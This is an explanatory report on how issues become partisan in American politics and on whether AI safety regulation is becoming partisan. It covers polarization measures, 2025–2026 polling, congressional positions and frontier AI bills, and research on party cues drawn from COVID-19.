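# Keeping AI safety bipartisan: how issues become partisan and what can prevent it

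## What makes an issue partisan and how it is measured

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over AI systems and their misuse to kill people on a large scale. Its advocates want governments to require developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the results and disclose serious incidents. Many also want a public authority that can block or slow a training run that looks dangerous. Companies can do some of this voluntarily, but binding rules need legislation. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, legislation usually needs votes from both Democrats and Republicans.

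Many advocates fear that AI safety will become one party's cause, as climate policy did. Politicians in the other party would then have a reason to vote against a bill regardless of its content, and they could repeal any that had passed once they returned to power. Judging how far this has gone requires careful use of terms, because "partisan" and "polarized" cover several conditions that can occur separately.

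### Disagreement and dislike

Issue polarization occurs when the two parties' supporters or politicians move apart on a particular question. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, regardless of the question. Researchers often measure it in surveys with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from cold to warm. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found Americans' feelings toward the opposing party grew steadily more negative.

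People's opinions on issues are only loosely connected to how much they dislike the other party. In *What About Affective Polarization?*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina (2024) cites work by Shanto Iyengar and coauthors arguing that people can dislike the other side without holding extreme opinions on issues. On a new subject like AI, Democrats and Republicans could start out agreeing about safety tests and end up divided because each side saw that the other supported them.

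People usually get that information from a party cue, a signal by which a party's leaders show supporters which side of a question the party takes. In the experiments that Erdogan and colleagues review, people often follow the cue no matter how weak the argument attached to it is. Similarly, studies of the 2016 campaign summarized in Fiorina's *Once More unto the Breach* found that some voters chose a candidate first and adopted that candidate's economic and cultural positions afterward. Leaders can also decline to give a cue, which leaves supporters without a party position to follow. When a commission of House Democrats criticized a federal AI bill in June 2026, Ted Lieu, vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, told reporters that the statement represented only the commission and not the party's leadership, according to the Miami Herald.

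Salience is how much weight voters and politicians give an issue compared with others. A common measure is Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Ordinary opinion polls don't measure salience, because people will give a view on almost anything an interviewer asks about. Salience matters because politicians can ignore a popular demand if few voters care much about it. Low salience helps people who want quiet cooperation, since party leaders gain little from fighting over an issue that few voters are following.

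### Voters and politicians

Politicians can divide over an issue while voters do not, and the reverse can also happen. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery?*, a study of Atlantic Canada, notes in its literature review that the evidence for division is stronger among politicians than among voters. AI may already be an issue that divides politicians but not voters. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found members splitting along party lines, while voters in both parties mostly oppose local data centers.

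Abortion shows how long the lag can be. Delegates to the two parties' presidential conventions had begun to diverge on it before the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade in 1973. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans began to separate only after 1992, according to survey data in Fiorina's *The Political Parties Have Sorted*. Over four decades, the average American consistently said abortion should be legal in about four of the six circumstances the survey asked about, even as people's opinions came to line up with their party.

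Political scientists call this lining up "party sorting." Fiorina thinks the research supports a general sequence in which politicians and activists sort first and the attentive public follows. If AI follows the same sequence, the behavior of members of Congress will give an earlier warning than polls of voters.

In the opposite case, voters disagree but politicians do not, because leaders of both parties back a policy that many of their own supporters reject. Votes in Congress then show a consensus, which a new candidate can break by siding with the unhappy voters.

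### The party gap

The simplest measure of division among voters is the party gap:

party gap = (% of Democrats who hold a view) − (% of Republicans who hold it)

The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats who hold a view minus the percentage of Republicans who do, in percentage points, so a negative gap means that the view is more common among Republicans. The gap means little without the two percentages behind it. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans want the government to require safety tests for frontier AI, while 35% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans want it to halt all large training runs. Both gaps are 15 points, but in a sample with equal numbers from each party, 77.5% support the tests and 27.5% support the halt. A Republican senator who votes for the tests is siding with most Republican voters, while a Democratic senator who votes for the halt is going against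 most Democratic voters. The gap would also be 15 points if 57% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans supported a policy, but then the two parties' majorities would be on opposite sides.

The partisan gap is also noisy because it combines the sampling error of two groups. If each survey reached 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, the margin of error on a 15-point gap would be about 6 points. Comparing two such surveys adds more error, so a change in the gap of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance.

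A harder problem is that the gap does not distinguish people changing their minds from people changing their party. Fiorina illustrates the difference with an imaginary electorate of 300 people. The last column below shows the party gap for his numbers, calculated from the share of each party that is liberal.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
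| Polarization without sorting | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| Sorting without polarization | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives | 100 points |

In the second row there are no moderates left, but the gap is unchanged. In the third the gap is 60 points larger, although the electorate contains exactly as many liberals, moderates and conservatives as before. Real sorting can happen when people change party to fit their opinions, when they change their opinions to fit their party, or when, over decades, younger voters with more consistent views replace older ones. Fiorina reports that people more often change their opinions than their party, though one study of abortion found the reverse. The tendency to change opinions rather than party matters for AI because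 few people have views on it strong enough to make them leave a party.

One way around the problem is to ignore party labels. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, used an algorithm to split Americans into two groups, each as like-minded as possible, based on their answers on many issues. They measured how far apart the groups were, how much people disagreed within each, and how equal the groups were in size. By this method, polarization in the United States rose between 1988 and 2024, mainly because the groups moved apart from 2008 to 2020. According to a University of Cambridge summary, most of that movement was on the liberal side, with the left 31.5% more socially liberal in 2024 than in 1988 and the right 2.8% more conservative.

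Fiorina reads the same series of national election surveys differently, noting that answers on issues such as health insurance and military spending clustered near the middle in 2020, much as they had in 1984. The two findings are compatible because many people can sit near the middle of each scale while the public still divides into two camps that disagree slightly but consistently, and because opinion has moved more on social questions than on economic ones. It seems safest to assume that a widening party gap on any one issue reflects some of both processes.

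### Cosponsors and roll calls

For politicians, there are better records than surveys. Members of Congress can sign on to a colleague's bill as cosponsors, and the party split among cosponsors is a quick test of whether the bill has support from both parties. The CHATBOT Act, a 2026 bill on children's use of AI chatbots, had one lead senator from each party, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). A bill with 40 Democratic cosponsors and two Republican ones has much weaker bipartisan support, though its supporters will also call it bipartisan.

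Cosponsoring a bill takes little effort, however. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024) found that at least 86% of Senate bills and 87% of House bills had cosponsors in each of the five Congresses it covered, and it describes a continuing dispute over what cosponsorship signifies. Raw counts of bills and signatures can also reflect the activity of a few members. On a single day in March 2023, for example, the Republican Andy Biggs and five colleagues introduced more than 500 spending-cut bills (*How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, 2026). Counts are less informative than who signed and whether those members usually cross party lines.

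Roll-call votes, which record how each member voted, carry more political risk for a politician. The party-gap formula works on them too. In December 2009 the Senate passed its health care bill 60 to 39. Every Democrat voted for it and every Republican who cast a vote opposed it, a gap of 100 points. But roll calls can miss conflict because leaders choose what comes to the floor. *A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment* (2025), a study of civil rights in the House, discusses the political scientist Eric Schickler's warning that the voting record captured only a fraction of the conflict, because senior southern Democrats dominated the House Rules Committee and blocked most civil rights bills before any vote. Schickler therefore also used speeches, bill sponsorships and petitions to force bills out of committee. Anyone tracking a new issue like AI safety, on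 which Congress has voted little, needs similar evidence.

### From specialists to party leaders

All these measures register a division that already exists. Punctuated-equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the early 1990s, is an influential account of how a quiet subject becomes a public fight. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the fact that attention is scarce. Congress and the president can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they leave thousands of others to "subsystems", small communities of specialists who work out of the public eye. Policy there changes in small steps. When a single interest dominates a subsystem, it becomes a "policy monopoly", which depends on an image of the subject that most people accept. Civilian nuclear power had a policy monopoly as long as people associated it with economic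 progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

The other arena is "macropolitics", where Congress as a whole, the president and the national press take up a subject and party leaders have reason to fight over it. An issue moves there when its image changes and when its advocates find new venues. A new image draws in people who had felt unqualified to intervene. The American system offers many venues, so a campaign that fails in Congress can try the states or the courts. Baumgartner and Jones cite welfare reform, which the states led, and tobacco, where Mississippi's attorney general promoted legal theories that others copied.

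Public and political attention to an issue can reinforce itself. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all peaked together in the late 1960s, during a period of major urban disorders. Congress passed a large crime bill in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three trends was the primary cause. Small events can also add up over years until policy changes suddenly. When attention fades, specialists take over the issue again, but the new laws and agencies often remain.

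The theory is more about attention than party. A subject can reach the top of the agenda and still win votes from both sides, as the 1968 crime bill did, and reaching it does not guarantee a major change in policy. Still, the theory poses a dilemma for AI safety advocates, because it holds that large policy changes seldom happen without wide public attention, which also brings in party leaders. Specialists can settle technical standards for testing and reporting among themselves, but a government power to halt training would be a much larger change and would probably need that attention. Advocates also may not get to choose when the attention comes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to AI data centers helped shape key races in that year's elections. Data centers and catastrophic risk are separate subjects, but voters and candidates have no particular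 reason to treat them separately.

### The votes needed in Washington

Those midterms gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027, but the Republican president, Donald Trump, can veto bills until January 2029. A minority in the Senate can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* applies these thresholds to the new Congress, using an NBC News estimate for the House and assuming that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

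| | Democratic seats | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 56 | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 56 | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 259 | 290 | 31 |

Democrats could change the filibuster rule with 51 of their own votes. They are divided over whether to do so, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026), and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) reports that at least four members of their caucus publicly oppose abolishing it. Abolishing the filibuster would still leave the veto in place. Republicans are in a weaker position than Democrats. To pass a bill overriding state AI laws, for example, they would need 16 Democratic senators to end debate and 42 House Democrats for a majority, and Democrats control the agenda in both chambers.

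Experts disagree about how much legislation can pass under these conditions. Casey Burgat of George Washington University told Stevenson that there was little room for bipartisan bills. Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution was more hopeful. She said so few senators sit near the center that a bill written to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. If she is right, a bill that can pass the Senate is closer to being veto-proof there than the table suggests, though the House would still have to find its 31. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute thought such coalitions had become conceivable, especially for proposals that return authority from the president to Congress. A bill giving a federal agency new powers over AI companies does not obviously do that.

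Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican support, which could make AI companies' internal safety records public. A law requiring tests of frontier models would still need votes from at least four Republican senators. It would also need President Trump's signature, unless enough Republicans joined Democrats to override a veto.

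## Where American voters and politicians stand on AI in late 2026

Most supporters of each party still wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, a month after President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Republicans and Democrats disagree more on questions that involve other countries or Trump, and their feelings about AI itself have been moving apart.

### Feelings about AI

In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). These figures count independents who lean toward a party as its supporters. The two parties' trends appear to have crossed. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans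 and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats.

Pollsters asked different questions in 2026, but their results suggest that the trends continued. In April, Fox News found that 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one. In October, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The gap was wider on whether AI is developing too fast. In a September 24–28 survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

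### Support for regulation

Most Republicans have not turned against regulating AI, despite warmer feelings about it. Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

Other pollsters worded the question differently. Interviewers for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. In May, Fox News pollsters asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September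 15 and 16, offered a choice between safety and innovation.

| Question | Source and date of survey | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | +7 |
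| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 |
| US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | Balara, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about +20 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | +24 |
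| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4% | 40% | −36 |
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | +65 |

The gaps of 6 and 7 points could be little more than sampling error. Gaps tend to be larger when answering the question also means judging the current administration. A Republican who told Annenberg's interviewers that the government had done "too little" was criticizing a Republican administration. This probably also explains the partisan gap in trust to regulate AI, which Pew measured among 3,605 adults two months after Trump returned to office. In that survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 36% trusted the United States, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

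Few of these questions concern catastrophic risk. The closest is from AP-NORC, which found that about 8 in 10 adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties in July for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of developers' models.

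### China, AI companies and Trump

Support for caution falls when a pollster mentions a tradeoff, which a question about "regulation" doesn't do. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. AP-NORC found a similar pattern without making respondents choose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm.

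International coordination is the only policy in the table on which most Republicans and most Democrats disagree. This is awkward for AI safety advocates, because the most obvious answer to the worry about China is an agreement that also binds China, and about 6 in 10 Republicans would rather the United States acted alone.

Republicans also trust most AI companies more than Democrats do. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* describes a Harris poll that scores the reputations of the country's most visible brands. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. For Anthropic, which ranked 15th overall to OpenAI's 68th, the gap was 1 point. These gaps are differences between reputation scores, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table.

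The Anthropic result is a little surprising because earlier in the year the company had publicly fought with the Trump administration, refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. By this measure, the fight had not made Anthropic a Democratic favorite and a Republican villain. One company's reputation is thin evidence, but it suggests that a quarrel with the administration does not automatically turn the president's voters against a developer.

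Voters are less divided over Trump's handling of AI than over Trump himself. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his overall performance but only 40% approved of his AI policy, with 18% disapproving and 42% unsure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his AI policy. Many Republicans evidently support Trump without having an opinion on his AI policy, so their views could move in either direction. Among the public as a whole, 57% said Trump had handled AI poorly in UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), up seven points from March, while 23% said he had handled it well. In the same poll, Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%.

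### How much voters care

AI became a higher priority for the public in 2026, mostly after August. Navigator Research asks people to pick the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. The faster rise after August came around the time when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about existential risk. By October AI was level with crime and taxes, but still far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

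Far fewer voters name AI when asked for the single biggest issue facing the country. The share was 1% in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 2% in its *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Both surveys came before the September warnings, so the figure may have risen since. Still, AI seems likely to be a secondary concern for a fifth of Americans and the main one for very few. That is probably enough for party leaders to want a position on it.

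### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls in September differed on which party has the advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported on September 15 that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on 1,074 likely voters, gave Democrats a "significant advantage". On September 29, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% among registered voters.

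Quinnipiac's other results suggest that the gap on AI probably didn't arise because its sample was more Democratic. Democrats led by 6 points on the economy and 3 on immigration in Quinnipiac's poll, but by 7 on each in the Times/Siena poll. On AI, the two polls differ by 15 points, about twice what chance would normally produce between two polls of 1,000 voters each.

The polls' timing is a better explanation. On September 14, Trump posted that an AI takeover was a hoax. The Times and Siena published their poll the next morning, so they had probably finished most or all of their interviews before the post. Rasmussen and Quinnipiac published theirs after voters had time to hear about it.

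But timing can't be the whole explanation, because AP-NORC also polled in late September and found a near tie, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Another 39% trusted neither party, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when respondents volunteered it, and just 13% did. Much of the Democratic lead in Quinnipiac's poll may therefore come from people who trust neither party and chose the one out of power when pressed. Even among partisans, only about half told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

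By March 2026, voters already did not trust either party to deal adequately with the problems AI would create, according to an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters reported by The Washington Times (2026). When Annenberg's survey compared Harris and Trump on eight issues, AI regulation had the smallest gap, though it was still 65 points. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said the two would have done about the same, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration.

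### Trump and the Republican leadership

Trump spent much of September dismissing the risk. In a speech in Ireland on September 13, he attributed the new safety warnings to "a lot of negative forces" (Basu 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). His "hoax" post on Truth Social followed, and it also dismissed the urgency of federal regulation (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the post, he put the idea of AI destroying humanity alongside the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. This is a very clear party cue because it groups AI safety with attacks that Republican voters already blame on Trump's opponents.

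The president's tone later softened. On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). By early December the task force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). These statements leave Republicans in Congress some room to support limited safeguards, but no assurance that the president would sign them.

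The September dispute was partly a response to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, who had called for slowing the race to build more capable models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, replied that companies worried about the pace could slow down without asking Washington to force their competitors to do the same. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, made the same argument and rejected an emergency moratorium. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so its leaders might sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. They might also want rules that entrench their lead, as Trump's allies in venture capital suspect, and the call for a slowdown is consistent with either motive.

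House Speaker Johnson did not deny the risk. He said he would bring the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs. But the House left for a six-week recess without acting. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

Other Republicans broke with the president more openly. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Senator Josh Hawley began investigating AI's existential risk. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas argued in December that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Republicans therefore differed a good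 deal, but the two with the most control over legislation in 2026, Trump and Johnson, were among the least enthusiastic about safeguards.

### Divisions among Democrats

Congressional Democrats agreed in September that AI was urgent but proposed different responses. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

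An earlier dispute was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released on June 4. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft combined twice-yearly audits of frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, and that other House Democrats rejected it within hours.

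Trahan and Obernolte tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Obernolte as the sponsor, with Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin among five original cosponsors. That version set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December Trahan had a revised version that left stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte was no longer listed on it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan said the two were still talking. The obstacle may well be whether to override state laws, since avoiding a patchwork was part of the original bill's appeal to Republicans.

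### The main federal proposals

Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills in 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table covers the main frontier AI proposals discussed that year. None had become law by December 4.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Democratic leads | Republican leads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Audits of frontier developers; three-year preemption of state laws | Lori Trahan | Jay Obernolte | Roll Call |
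| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic-risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size | Trahan | Obernolte, Scott Franklin | Ripon Advance |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development | Greg Casar, with Bernie Sanders (independent) | none | Basu |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and report them | Amy Klobuchar | John Thune | Basu |
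| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Richard Blumenthal | Josh Hawley | Solender |
| Lieu–Moran bill | A "kill switch" that a person can activate | Ted Lieu | Nathaniel Moran | Solender |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator, independent evaluations and power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Trahan | none | Hashim and colleagues |
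| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Adam Schiff | none | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and developer liability | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs | Celeste Maloy | Hashim and colleagues |

The Thune–Klobuchar plan had the most powerful Republican backer, since Thune leads the party in the Senate. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill within a week. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills under consideration in December, the last three in the list, and do not include the Thune–Klobuchar plan.

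Those three bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It's also the only one of the three with a Republican behind it. Maloy is a co-lead on the outline, which was released on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This suggests that a weaker bill won't always attract more Republicans.

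The MONITOR Act has no Republican sponsor, but Hashim and colleagues think its approval requirement would in effect formalize the Trump administration's own approach to new models. So Democrats and the administration are closer on the government's power to hold back a model than their statements suggest, though a president who uses that power informally may not be willing to sign a law that obliges the next president to use it.

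### Where the parties have divided

Republican and Democratic voters largely agree that AI needs rules and should stay under human control. They are divided over coordination with other countries and over Trump's record. They are less divided over a slowdown. Most Republicans say AI is moving too fast, but support for a slowdown is likely to shrink if opponents can describe it as a gift to China. A bill requiring testing would start with much firmer support among Republican voters than an international treaty to limit training.

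Politicians have divided more than voters, though the partisan split is not yet firm. Republicans helped lead both versions of the Trahan–Obernolte proposal in the summer, but two of the three main bills in December had only Democratic sponsors and the third had one Republican. Some of this change may reflect the argument over preemption and the incoming Democratic Congress rather than a hardening Republican view of AI risk. The next presidential race could make the split firmer. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes "clear dividing lines" already separating the front-runners for 2028.

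## How voters follow party leaders, as seen in COVID-19

Many Republicans were still unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy in September 2026. Voters who are unsure about an issue often end up adopting the view of their party's leaders. The COVID-19 pandemic is an unusually well-documented example. Like catastrophic AI risk, it was a technical danger that most Americans knew little about at first, but within months Democrats and Republicans were responding to it differently.

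### How a party cue works

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller proposed an influential model of this process called Receive-Accept-Sample. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, from Masaryk University, explains that people who follow an issue closely are more likely to hear and understand what politicians say about it. People resist arguments that conflict with their loyalties and values only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Someone who doesn't know that an argument comes from the other party has no partisan reason to reject it. When an interviewer later asks for an opinion, people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

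The first two steps multiply:

chance of adopting an argument = chance of hearing it × chance of accepting it once heard

Suppose Democratic leaders argue for safety tests of frontier AI and Republican leaders argue against them. The invented numbers below show how many voters would adopt the Democratic argument.

| | Hear it | Democrats who accept it once heard | Republicans who accept it once heard | Democrats who adopt it | Republicans who adopt it | Party gap |
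|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive voters | 80% | 70% | 10% | 56% | 8% | 48 points |
| Inattentive voters | 20% | 60% | 40% | 12% | 8% | 4 points |

Attentive voters end up much further apart because they hear more and know who is making the argument. If Republican leaders made the same argument, attentive Republicans would have no partisan reason to resist it, and the gap would mostly close.

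Real surveys show the same pattern. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) examined a 2008 survey of registered voters on eight issues, including taxes, the Iraq war and handguns, and found the parties furthest apart among the best informed. In the best-informed quarter of the sample, 84% of people who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of everyone else. A view on taxes doesn't imply a view on abortion, so many of these people had probably learned from their party which opinions go together. But Zaller concedes that a single survey can't rule out the possibility that informed people reason their way to similar conclusions from shared values.

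### Do voters choose the party or the policy first?

Interviewing the same people repeatedly can separate these explanations by showing which came first, the policy view or the choice of candidate. Gabriel Lenz did this for the book *Follow the Leader?* and summarized the results during the 2012 campaign in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*. Voters rarely switched candidates because of their earlier policy views. They usually chose a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopted that candidate's policies. Lenz found this in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections.

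Experiments can test the influence of a politician's position more directly. *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, a summary from the research network EGAP, describes a trial in which voters received letters from a politician. A letter that merely stated the politician's position made voters more likely to support a policy they had previously opposed. The researchers found no evidence that a long justification did the same.

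In 2013 and again in 2016, researchers asked the same New Zealanders about changing the national flag. Between the two surveys, a referendum had made the issue partisan. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters' Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*, 30.5% of National Party voters and 27.5% of Labour voters moved toward their leader's position. Some would have changed their answers over three years anyway, so these figures probably overstate the leaders' influence.

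Other researchers think voters pay more attention to a policy's content. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) measured Danish voters' attitudes to the European Union, then followed the same voters through a referendum campaign on joining a new European institution. Voters who learned their party's position adopted it if it fitted their attitudes or if they were ambivalent about Europe. They resisted it if it conflicted with their attitudes.

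Zaller came to think that his original model had overstated leaders' power. He cites Lenz's finding that when partisans vote, they give little weight to opinions they have borrowed from leaders. He also argues that politicians often follow "latent" opinions, which polls may miss but could become important later. For example, President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls did not show that voters felt so strongly about it.

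On this evidence, Republican leaders could probably sway their supporters on unfamiliar details, such as who should audit a frontier model. Most voters in both parties already consider it important that AI stay under human control, so leaders would have more trouble persuading their supporters otherwise.

### The first months of COVID-19

American leaders disagreed about COVID-19 before most voters had any experience of it. As early as January 2020, the Trump administration compared it to seasonal flu and said it was under control. Jon Green and colleagues analyzed all 30,887 tweets that members of Congress posted about the virus from January 17 to March 31. Democrats emphasized health, while Republicans focused on China and business. The researchers' algorithm could identify a member's party from a tweet's text and date 76% of the time, according to Ohio State University's *Twitter posts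 reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19* (2020). Green said polarization appeared "pretty quickly" once the parties began to work out the political implications.

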